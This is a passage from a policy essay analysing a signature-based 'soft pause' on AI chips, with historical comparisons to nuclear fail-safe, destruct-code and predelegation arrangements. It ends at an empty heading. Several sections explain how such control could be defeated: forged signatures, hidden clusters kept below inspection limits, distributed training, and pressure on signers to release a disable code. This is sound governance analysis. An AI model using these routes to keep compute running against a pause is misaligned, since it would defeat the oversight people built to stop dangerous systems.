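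A possible compromise is a grace week, in which the chips would keep running for one more week after a permission expired and stop only if the signers failed to provide a full set of signatures twice in a row. On the same assumptions, this would cut the yearly risk of a false halt under a 3-of-3 rule to about 0.05 per cent, and every signer would keep a veto. But an intended halt would take a week longer, so the chips could run for up to two weeks after a signer learned of a danger.

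| Rule | False halt, per year | Missed halt in real danger | Longest delay before a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.5% | 12.5% | 7 days |
| 2-of-3 | 0.016% | 50% | 7 days |
| 3-of-3 with a grace week | 0.05% | 12.5% | 14 days |

The last row assumes that a signer who refuses once will refuse again a week later. In practice, the other signers would spend that week trying to change that signer's mind.

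These calculations assume that the three bodies fail or err independently, which is generous. A war, a network failure or a flaw in shared signing equipment could stop all three bodies from signing at once, and neither a lower quorum nor a spare signer would help. If this happened in only 1 week out of 10,000, the yearly risk under the 2-of-3 rule would rise from 0.016 to about 0.5 per cent. The bodies can also make the same mistake about danger. If all three read the same misleading safety report, a 3-of-3 rule could result in as many missed halts as a 2-of-3 rule.

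The protection from the grace week depends on failures being short. If one failure in ten lasted into a second week, the yearly risk would be about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. A failure caused by a lost key would last much longer. Petrie (2025) warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorising keys, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. In case communications fail, he proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

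### The price of a signature

The same vetoes give each signer something to sell. Suppose that a halt would cost the refuser *h* and everyone else *L*, and that the others offer a payment *t* for the missing signature. By agreeing, the others gain *L* − *t*, because they avoid the halt but have to pay. The refuser gains *h* + *t*. If they split the total gain evenly, then *L* − *t* = *h* + *t*, and the payment is

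*t* = (*L* − *h*) / 2.

With *L* = 100, a refuser who would lose 10 collects 45, while one who would lose 100 collects nothing. If a refuser would lose more than everyone else combined, the refuser pays instead.

An even split is only a convenient assumption. It means taking the two sides to be equally patient and skilled, and everyone to believe the threat. The "payment" might also be a trade concession or a committee seat. The formula still shows which way the bargaining power moves.

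Buterin's signatures cover either every device or none, so a signer with chips of its own cannot threaten the others without threatening itself, which reduces what it can demand. Suppose a worldwide halt would cost 100 in total, and a country that would bear 30 of it effectively controls one of the signers. The others would bear 70, and the country could demand 20. If the licences instead named individual chips, as in Petrie's designs, and the country found a way to keep its own chips licensed, its loss would fall to zero and it could demand 35.

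A neutral body with no chips has nothing of that kind to lose, so it could demand 50, more than any chip owner could. Buterin requires that one signer have no military ties, probably to get independent judgement. This requirement could easily give the strongest bargaining position to the signer with the least at stake. However, such a body might have little use for money, and its member states could cut its budget if it abused its position. But those states might want concessions of their own, and could use its signature to get them.

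The link between chips and restraint also weakens if a country evades the scheme. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions on compute give states a reason to build separate supply chains. A country with a secret stock of unlocked chips would lose less in a halt, so it could refuse more credibly.

A 2-of-3 rule would remove most of this bargaining and nearly all of the accidental halts, but a lone dissenter would lose the veto. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule keeps the veto but creates a new opportunity for bargaining every week, whereas a start permission exposes the others to that risk only once.

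### The cost of a switch nobody uses

Buterin argues that merely having the ability to pause would do little harm to developers until a critical moment arrives. This was reasonable for the AI industry of January 2025, but the harm grows as more work depends on the chips.

AI companies' spending is one measure of that growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Given the outage figures above, the plain 3-of-3 rule would idle the chips in 0.3 per cent of weeks. If every chip had the lock and each false halt lasted a week, the wasted computing would cost an average of about $1.3 million a year at Anthropic's 2023 spending and about $120 million at the 2026 rate. These sums exclude losses to customers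 whose own work stopped, which could well be larger.

The threat of a halt grows in the same way. If *L* and *h* both rise tenfold, the price of a signature also rises tenfold, and a holder can collect it without stopping any chips.

Dependence on AI also puts more pressure on an honest signer to keep signing. If that pressure raised each signer's chance of wrongly signing from 50 to 80 per cent, a 3-of-3 rule would miss 51 per cent of the halts it should produce, and a 2-of-3 rule would miss 90 per cent. The hardware would take years to spread, so by the time the signers first had this power, the world would depend on AI far more than it did when Buterin wrote.

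Petrie and colleagues suggest softening a halt by letting every chip continue a basic set of safe activities. This need not favour any owner, because the exemption would apply to the activity, whoever owned the chip. But it requires a way to distinguish safe work from dangerous work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Slowing every chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed avoids the need to distinguish between activities, but a hospital system that needed more than that would still fail.

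### Whether less compute would slow AI

Buterin gives two reasons to expect a cut in compute to work. AI quality has depended heavily on available compute through several generations. And in a fast-moving struggle between people and a runaway AI, cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide who wins.

The second reason fits badly with a weekly signature. A refusal takes effect only when the last permission expires, which takes three and a half days on average and up to seven. A fast struggle might be over by then. If the data centres' owners were cooperating, they could turn the machines off themselves. The signature is better suited to a slower emergency in which some owners want to keep their machines running.

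Anthropic's account of its own progress bears on the first reason. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed how developers might limit the pace of AI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He credited rapid progress in algorithms, and considered training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

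This weakens laws that count operations more than it weakens the soft pause. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), notes that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so some very capable models could escape it. The weekly signature has no such threshold, and withholding it would stop all the industrial chips, whatever they are working on.

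Better algorithms could still shorten a pause. If they tripled the efficiency of training every year during the pause, developers could make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 per cent cut in about 4.2. Buterin's one to two years would then be close to the longest delay that the 90 per cent cut could provide.

But researchers need chips to find better algorithms, since they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a tenth of the compute, progress falls to 35 per cent of its former rate. With a hundredth, it falls to 13 per cent. That changes the result considerably:

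| Cut in compute | Time to recover if research keeps its pace | Time to recover if research slows as in Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 33 years |

The last figure stretches the formula well beyond its intended use, and the threefold yearly gain is only an illustration. The slowdown could be even stronger because AI systems now do part of the research, so a cut in compute also removes some of the labour. It could also be stronger because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers confined to small runs would lose much of that benefit.

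Anthropic credits much of its progress to algorithms, yet it has been quadrupling its spending on compute every year. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that compute remains important to AI research, according to 自由時報. So Buterin's basic claim still holds, and a deep cut in compute would very probably slow AI.

A more serious problem is the compute that keeps running during a pause. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan assumes that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, but smaller clusters may now be dangerous too. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's Claude models, not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that a developer using the latest methods would still need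 about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

Carrying out 10²⁶ operations in a year does not take a large number of chips. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and 30 per cent of that in practice, so about 10,700 H100s would be enough. Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a hidden cluster just below that size could almost complete such a run in a year. If the world had only a million comparable chips, a 99 per cent cut would leave 10,000 in use. They might be scattered across many owners, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. A cut that leaves 1 to 10 per cent of compute available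 is therefore a weaker barrier than it seemed in January 2025.

Anyone who could forge one week's set of Buterin's signatures could restart every chip in the world, which could end the pause altogether. Each of Petrie's licences unlocks only a single circuit. To protect against broken cryptography, Petrie wants to mix several kinds of lock in each chip, including some that rely on a store of secret numbers instead of public signatures. Those secrets have to differ from chip to chip, so they do not suit a signature that works on every chip. Ansari adds that if a cryptographic method built into hardware later proves weak, the owner has to replace the hardware. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet.

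## Bombers that turned back without orders and missiles that cannot be recalled

In 1958 Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, adopted a procedure that was much closer to the weekly signature than any lock on a warhead is. On warning of an attack, its crews could take off and fly towards their targets, but only as far as a set point. They needed a radio message, the "go" word, to fly further, and they turned back if they didn't receive it.

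### The fail-safe procedure

The Air Force called this "fail safe". Its chief of staff explained to the other service chiefs in March 1958 why it was needed (U.S. Air Force, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). Early warning of an attack was poor, national leaders could not quickly decide how to respond, and the command lacked the authority to launch its bombers while those leaders decided. He had therefore ordered that, from 1 March, the bombers on alert take off automatically in a defence emergency. President Eisenhower approved the system, also known as "positive control", in 1958, according to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001).

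A contemporary magazine article, Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, describes the steps:

1. When radar showed something that nobody could identify, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, or a deputy picked one of many prepared war plans and sent it to some or all of about 70 bases.
2. The alert crews took off for their fail-safe point, which varied with the mission. They did not know whether this was a test.
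3. A crew that reached the point without coded orders to continue had to turn back.
4. A crew that did receive such orders checked them with its base, in case an enemy had sent them, and then needed a further order confirming them. Unless he was out of action, only the president could give the final order to attack.
5. Headquarters could still call the aircraft home at any time before it dropped its bombs.

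A bomber crew that had received no orders by the fail-safe point turned back by default. Once a crew had received its orders and passed that point, the default was to continue to the target, and the crew would turn back only if it received a stop order.

The procedure worked only if crews obeyed it, because nothing on the aircraft enforced it. Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot quoted in Burr (2010), wrote that the B-52 bomber had no electronic interlock to prevent its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. By contrast, a chip that needed a weekly signature to keep running would stop without one, even if its owner wanted it to continue.

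### When one failure in twenty is tolerable

In tests over several months, the Air Force got the "go" word to 95 per cent of the aircraft on the mission, and it expected to approach 100 per cent soon. A 5 per cent failure rate was acceptable because a crew that missed the message went home while the others continued, so each failure removed only one bomber from the attack. A commander who wanted 100 bombers to go on could launch about 105.

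When every chip depends on the same signature, they all stop if it fails to arrive. If a full set of signatures arrived in 95 per cent of weeks, the world's industrial AI chips would all stop two or three times a year on average, and the chance of a year without a halt would be 7 per cent (0.95⁵²). Licences for individual chips, as in Petrie's designs, could fail one at a time, more like the bombers. If each licence had a separate 5 per cent chance of not arriving, about 5 per cent of the chips would be idle in any week.

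Another advantage of the bombers was that they would turn back even if every radio failed, which was usually the right outcome because almost every alarm was false. The "go" word had to get through only in a nuclear war. AI chips would need signatures to keep running, which the signers would want except during a pause, so the signatures would have to get through every week.

However, the 95 per cent figure comes from peacetime tests and is weak evidence of what would have happened in a war. The Soviet Union could have jammed the radios or destroyed the headquarters, and then all the crews might have missed the message at once and gone home. It had a strong reason to try, since success would have turned back the whole force without shooting down any aircraft. The command prepared for the loss of its headquarters by keeping a second command post in the air from February 1961, as Burr notes.

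Even the system for sending the order to take off was unreliable at first. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that daily tests of the telephones that alerted the bases still showed a high rate of malfunctions in mid-1958, months after the order for automatic launch. The crews had 15 minutes to get off the ground, and the command wanted passing on the alarm to take only a minute and a half of that.

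### What the ability to turn back made possible

The Air Force was willing to launch bombers on weak evidence because they could turn back. The chief of staff expected future warning radars to pick up false targets. He wrote that in such cases the country would not want to launch missiles that "could not be turned back", but it could launch bombers "without the slightest risk".

That was an exaggeration, because bombers can crash and the other side can see them coming. The Soviet Union accused the United States of sending bombers towards it over mere radar blips. Time replied that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in such an emergency. But the same article says that the United States had sometimes put alert crews in the air so that they would show up on Soviet radar, for example during the Suez crisis of 1956. Because the United States could call the bombers back, the risk of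 launching them was low enough to use them as a threat.

The command then went further and tried keeping armed bombers in the air all the time. Its first trial, called Head Start, ran from September to December 1958 at a base in Maine. Crews flew over Canada and Greenland, refuelled in the air and received frequent coded messages that required no answer. Most of these messages were tests, but a real one would have sent the crews to war. The regular messages probably also helped crews notice radio failures, because the messages would stop if something was wrong with the radio.

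The main danger of airborne alert was accidents. One B-52 caught fire at the Maine base in June 1958, and another crashed on a nearby farmhouse in early September. Eisenhower did not let the Head Start bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October. Airborne alert became routine a few years later. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the command flew as many as 75 armed missions a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Airborne alert ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris. The recall procedure had not failed in either case, but it had made constant flights with nuclear weapons seem safe enough to attempt.

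### Missiles and the refusal to fit a destruct mechanism

In July 1960, planners at the National Security Council noted that bombers could be recalled, but doubted that the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a radar warning alone (National Security Archive, 2019). Radar would give at most 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the planners considered it essential to avoid launching on a false alarm.

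By the end of the 1970s, the American war plan nevertheless included an option to launch missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. In 1958, the Air Force had been willing to risk acting on a warning only with bombers. William Odom, a White House official, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to support this option and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, but his superiors kept it. In a false alarm that Burr describes, someone had put an exercise tape into a warning computer, and President Carter's national security adviser heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned of the mistake.

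A missile on a test flight carries explosives so that a safety officer on the ground can destroy it by radio if it goes off course. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions a test of the Navy's Trident II in which the officer came within seconds of destroying the missile. But the United States has never put this system on missiles that carry real warheads.

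The missiles had no recall or self-destruct mechanism because General Power's command feared that the Soviets would learn how to blow up the entire missile force in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes Power, by way of the journalist Eric Schlosser, as warning that such a mechanism would give informed enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon.

This objection is stronger than the military's objection to PALs. An enemy who steals a destruct code could disarm the owner from a distance, whereas one who steals the code to a lock still has to reach the weapon, and the owner can still use it. An enemy might be tempted to attack even if it only mistakenly believed it had the destruct codes.

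The refusal is in tension with a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that, if it launched a weapon by accident, it would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked former officials and searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors, but found no official study of how to keep that promise.

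### Frankel's destruct code

Frankel then worked out how the government could do it without giving an enemy the power that Power feared. His system has five steps:

1. **Detection.** Sensors at the silos would report every launch, and the satellites that watch for the heat of Soviet missiles would also see American ones. A cruise missile gives off too little heat, so it would carry a small transmitter to announce its own launch.
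2. **Decision.** Only people with the authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorised. If the president delegated the authority to launch, the authority to destroy would go to the same level.
3. **Signal.** Satellites would relay a destruct code to the missile. Frankel calculated that a transmitter of no more than 12 watts would be enough.
4. **Destruction.** The warhead would blow up in space, preferably near the highest point of its flight.
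5. **Notification.** The country under threat would receive the missile's time of launch, position and path, so that it could watch the destruction.

Just switching the warhead off would be cheaper, but the other country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. Frankel worried that even a conventional explosion could be faked, so he considered a very small nuclear explosion, whose X-rays would prove to the other country that the warhead was gone. A pause in AI raises a similar problem, because governments that stop their own chips will want proof that their rivals' chips have stopped too.

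The destruct code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, with an identical copy inside the missile. There are about 4.3 billion such strings. If the missile allowed only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about 1 chance in 43 million of hitting on the code. Intercepting one code would not help the enemy predict the next.

The owner would also change the codes from time to time, in case a spy had seen them. The missile would generate a new code, combine it with a secret key of the same length and send the result to headquarters. Frankel's rule for combining them puts a 1 wherever the two digits match and a 0 wherever they differ:

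| | |
|---|---|
| New code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Secret key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Result sent | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

Headquarters recovers the new code by applying the same rule to the result and its own copy of the key. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing, provided nobody uses the key twice. This method, called a one-time pad, does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so advances in code-breaking do not weaken it.

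They do not need to break the code if they can steal it. Frankel suggested storing the codes for different groups of missiles in different places, so that one theft would expose only part of the force. He also suggested splitting each code among several centres and requiring *n* of the *m* pieces to rebuild it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a spy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the piece at any one centre, and that each centre has a 5 per cent chance of being out of contact when the owner needs it. If these events are independent, the results are:

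| Pieces needed | Chance that an enemy can destroy the missile | Chance that the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The 2-of-3 rule makes false halts rarer than they would be with a single centre, because a thief would have to steal from two centres to cause one. It also makes missed halts rarer, because the owner can lose one centre and still order a halt. A spy high enough in the chain of command could defeat the rule by compromising all three centres.

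Frankel admitted that no design could rule out espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel therefore proposed a second code, the "disable code", which would switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, headquarters could send the disable code, which would make a stolen destruct code useless. Nobody could switch the mechanism back on remotely.

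He would keep the disable codes at a higher level of command than the launch codes. Headquarters could then destroy a missile that a junior commander had fired through a misunderstanding. But someone planning an unauthorised launch would have a reason to steal the disable code, because they could use it to make the missile unstoppable.

### Who would accept it

Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were implacably opposed to locks on their missiles. They were also extremely uncomfortable with a destruct system, mainly because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable, but they showed some preference for it over a lock. Frankel reasoned that a lock prevents a commander from firing, whereas a destruct system acts after he has fired and is no longer responsible for the missile. He does not say how many commanders he consulted, and the Navy later accepted a lock. Still,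 the preference makes sense, because people who operate a machine may object less to a distant authority that can reverse their actions than to one whose permission they need before they can act.

A destruct system would also change when leaders were willing to launch, because it would give them about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether a warning was genuine. Frankel thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more believable and so a better deterrent. He acknowledged that a president might use the system to "play chicken", launching missiles to frighten the other side and destroying them at the last moment. He dismissed the possibility because nothing in the previous 40 years suggested that leaders would do it.

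The history of the bombers is less reassuring. Leaders could recall bombers, and they used them to send signals, first in the crisis over Suez and then in the one over Cuba. A president would probably be more careful with a missile, because it is a much more alarming signal. But the Air Force had already shown that people launch more readily when they think they can undo the launch, and a reliable way to pause AI could likewise encourage developers to run systems they would otherwise have considered too risky.

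John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, the head of a technology company, revived the idea in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2024. They argued that officials had for two generations underestimated how well engineers could protect a missile from enemy signals. Their design would use a one-way radio link, with codes crews would load just before launch. The link could reach the missile throughout its half-hour flight, except for about a minute when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio waves. A message could make the rocket destroy itself, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead. They wanted the Pentagon to include the link in Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman III. The Pentagon does not appear to have taken up the proposal.

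Loading the codes late would leave a spy little time to steal them. But the plan assumes that nobody has tampered with the electronics, and Power was worried about the kind of informed agent who might do that.

Frankel was concerned mainly with unauthorised launches, but Allen and Levin also wanted a president to be able to use the link to call off an authorised attack if it turned out to be a mistake or the two sides made peace. That rules out Frankel's safeguard, because a president who sends the disable code can no longer call off the attack. If he holds the code back, the missiles remain open to sabotage in the middle of a war.

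### Cancelling a launch vote

The Minuteman system has a stop order that crews can use before lift-off. Each squadron has 50 silos and five launch centres, and any of the centres can command any of the silos, according to Adkins in *ICBM Command and Control*. A launch normally needs votes from two crews. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the second vote can come from another launch centre or from a command aircraft. A crew can try to inhibit a launch, but several other centres can override the attempt, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

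A committee of outside scientists and officials examined an early version of this system in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). If the two officers in one centre sent a launch order by mistake or out of disloyalty, another centre could send an INHIBIT command, which put the missiles on hold. But an enemy agent could have used the same command to block a genuine launch, so the designers let a second launch order, from a different centre, start the countdown despite the INHIBIT command.

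| Commands sent | What the missiles did |
|---|---|
| One launch order | Launched after six hours, in case the other centres no longer existed |
| One launch order, then INHIBIT | Stayed on hold |
| Launch orders from two centres, with or without INHIBIT | Started the countdown |

One crew thus had six hours to stop another from starting a war alone. It could not overrule two crews who agreed. Strategic Air Command had rejected a destruct mechanism for fear of sabotage but accepted this stop order, probably because a single saboteur could do little with it.

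The committee found a serious flaw in how the missiles responded to an INHIBIT command. They stayed primed, so a single launch order from another centre would fire them. Some crews might not know this, and the missiles remained primed until someone had visited every silo. The committee expected the officers to be "quite trigger happy" by then, and warned that one disturbed person could now cause a launch. It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay, as long as no single officer could block a launch permanently.

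One of the designs it studied abolished INHIBIT. Each launch order would expire after about five minutes. If no second crew agreed within that time, the missiles would return to normal automatically, so there would be no stop command for an enemy agent to misuse. But a lone surviving centre could never launch. The designers proposed that it query the other centres and that, if none replied, the missiles accept its orders without a second crew's agreement.

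Crews also had improvised ways to stop a launch. Blair, the former launch officer, cites a 1962 manual that told them what to do if a fault left a missile partly ready to fire: start a calibration of its guidance system, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he says, the command's only other idea was to park a truck in neutral on the silo lid, so that if the lid slid open, the truck might fall in and crush the missile. Security teams did park trucks on silo lids several times during the Cold War. The method was crude, but an enemy would have needed a truck and a crew at every silo to use it against the whole force.

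### Who would attack the power to halt AI

If a system can be halted, anyone who wants it halted may try to use that power. The Soviet Union would have liked to stop American missiles, so the Air Force rejected a destruct mechanism and made sure that no single crew could block a launch. A country with few AI chips, or with a secret stock of unlocked ones, might want to stop everyone else's. A criminal might want to stop them for ransom, and a campaigner might want to stop them because he believed that AI should stop for good.

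The weekly signature would make their task easy, because an attacker could stop the chips under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule by preventing just one of the three bodies from signing. The attacker could cut off its communications, wreck its equipment or threaten its staff. Misusing Frankel's system would be harder, since it would require obtaining a secret code. Under Buterin's rule, an attacker would need to forge a signature only to keep the chips running during a pause, so the rule protects much better against people who want to escape a pause than against people who want to cause one.

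Frankel's disable code, which would turn off the signature requirement if someone attacked the signers, looks like a possible remedy. It could also defeat a pause, depending on who held it. Chip owners would use it as soon as a pause began, and so would a government that wanted to exempt its own military.

If the code required all three signers, any one of them could preserve the pause by refusing. But they could send the code only while all three were still able to act, so it would help only against an attack they saw coming. Someone who wanted AI to be unstoppable could try to frighten them into sending it. A missile flies for half an hour, whereas a chip may work for years. If nobody could reverse the code, a brief crisis could end all control over the existing hardware.

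The signers could limit the damage by making the code expire, say after 13 weeks. It would then be like a signature that stays valid for an unusually long time. During those 13 weeks, it would protect the chips from sabotage, but no signer could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Adding an emergency stop order would not help much, since owners can block the signal from reaching their chips.

The disable code made sense for missiles because their owner would at some point want them to be unstoppable, whereas the soft pause exists to prevent AI from becoming unstoppable. The Minuteman rule, under which one crew could delay a launch but not veto it, seems easier to adapt. One missing signature might stop the chips for two weeks, after which they would run again unless a second signer also refused. An attacker who silenced one signer would gain only two weeks, and a holdout would have much less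 bargaining power, although the rules would have to prevent either from immediately causing another pause.

An honest signer who alone saw a danger could also impose a halt of only two weeks. Suppose, as before, that each signer has a 50 per cent chance of signing when the danger is real, and that those who refuse keep refusing. The chance of a halt would be 87.5 per cent, as under the 3-of-3 rule, but the chance of a halt longer than two weeks would be 50 per cent.

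## What nuclear forces do when their leaders cannot be reached

If a country's missiles stay locked until a few leaders send a code, an enemy can disable the missiles without hitting them, by killing those leaders or cutting their communications. Strategists call this a decapitation strike.

Suppose the leaders have a 20 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and getting the unlock code to their forces. If nothing else can unlock the weapons, the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of facing no retaliation, however many missiles survive. With a backup that releases the weapons in 70 per cent of the cases where the leaders fail, that chance falls to 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.3). But the backup might also release the weapons when nobody has attacked, because leaders lose contact for harmless reasons too.

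Governments can try to protect their leaders. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that Russia was still building command posts deep under the Urals after the Cold War. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear control system, however modern it already was. Since no bunker is certain to survive, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also changed what their nuclear forces would do if their leaders could not be reached.

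### Advance authority for American commanders

In April 1956 President Eisenhower gave air-defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Knight-Boyle explains that the country then had no efficient way to send a presidential order to its forces. Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and then spent more than two years tightening the detailed instructions his officials drafted.

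Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the result. A few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, could use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach the president. The instructions covered only major attacks:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
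- an attack by missiles or aircraft on a major American force
- a major assault on foreign territory where such a force was stationed
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

They mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

How much a commander could do depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarized the rules for President Johnson in 1964, in a document the National Security Archive has published. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. If the Soviet Union attacked American forces abroad, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as he could without losing his command. If that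 failed, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union only if Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States itself and nobody could reach the president.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required both a loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs and an attack confirmed by procedures the president had approved before the commander could act on his own. His authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, so a surviving leader could still order them to stop.

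Eisenhower worried that officers might take on this authority by accident. He did not want commanders to pass it further down without his approval. He expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions were also kept secret because his secretary of state feared that allies who learned of them might restrict the use of American weapons or expel American forces.

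Because the arrangement was secret, it did little to deter a decapitation strike. An enemy who does not know about a backup still expects to gain by killing the leaders. Johnson even denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Bundy had warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this, and Johnson approved a similar version in March 1964 under the code name Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) revealed that, until 1968, these orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared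 during an attack on the United States. Commanders were to launch even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this, and he agreed the next day. Commanders could now limit their response and direct it at the country that had attacked, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The old orders had fixed the response before anyone could know who would attack or with what weapons.

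Later presidents withdrew more of this authority. Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal delegation, which covered the air defence of North America, seems to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better communications and warning also made the delegations less necessary. Burr, however, wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any advance authority survived.

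Delegated authority to use nuclear weapons is useless to a commander who cannot unlock them. Blair wrote that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack. If he was right, the locks restrained the crews much more than they restrained the headquarters above them.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. A crew opens its letter only if it concludes that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). Officials destroy the letters unopened when the next prime minister takes over.

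*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the most authoritative public account. Gower commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name "nuclear deputies" to decide if the prime minister dies. The prime minister's letter to submarine commanders is for use if an attack has killed the deputies too, or has damaged the communications network so badly that an order might not get through.

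Officials brief each new prime minister on the options, and nobody else knows which one he or she has chosen. Public accounts since a 2008 BBC radio programme, *The Human Button*, usually list four options. The prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia.

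Gower thinks the letters deter an attack even if they forbid retaliation, because an enemy cannot rule it out. This works only because the government has admitted that the letters exist, which it did formally in 2008. Before then, British secrecy had the same drawback as Eisenhower's.

The commander has to decide whether the government is gone, and he cannot simply ask London. A missile submarine on patrol listens but does not normally transmit, because a transmission could give away its position. Gower says the checks involve many steps and take considerable time, but their details are secret, though an older rule from 1983 is public. According to *Letters of last resort*, a commander could then open a first letter, from the head of the fleet, after an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without naval communications. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's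 letter, so four hours of silence did not by itself allow him to fire.

Gower attributes the absence of coded locks on British missiles to this policy. If the code were kept ashore, an attack that destroyed the government could destroy the code too, and a letter ordering retaliation would be useless. UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports that a minister told Parliament that control over the use of the weapons remained solely with the prime minister. He was describing who has the authority, which no lock ashore enforces.

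Britain relies instead on procedure, including a rule that two officers other than the commander must authenticate a firing order. An enemy would struggle to find the submarine, so its commander loses little by spending days on his checks. An American general had much less time because his bombers were sitting on known airfields.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

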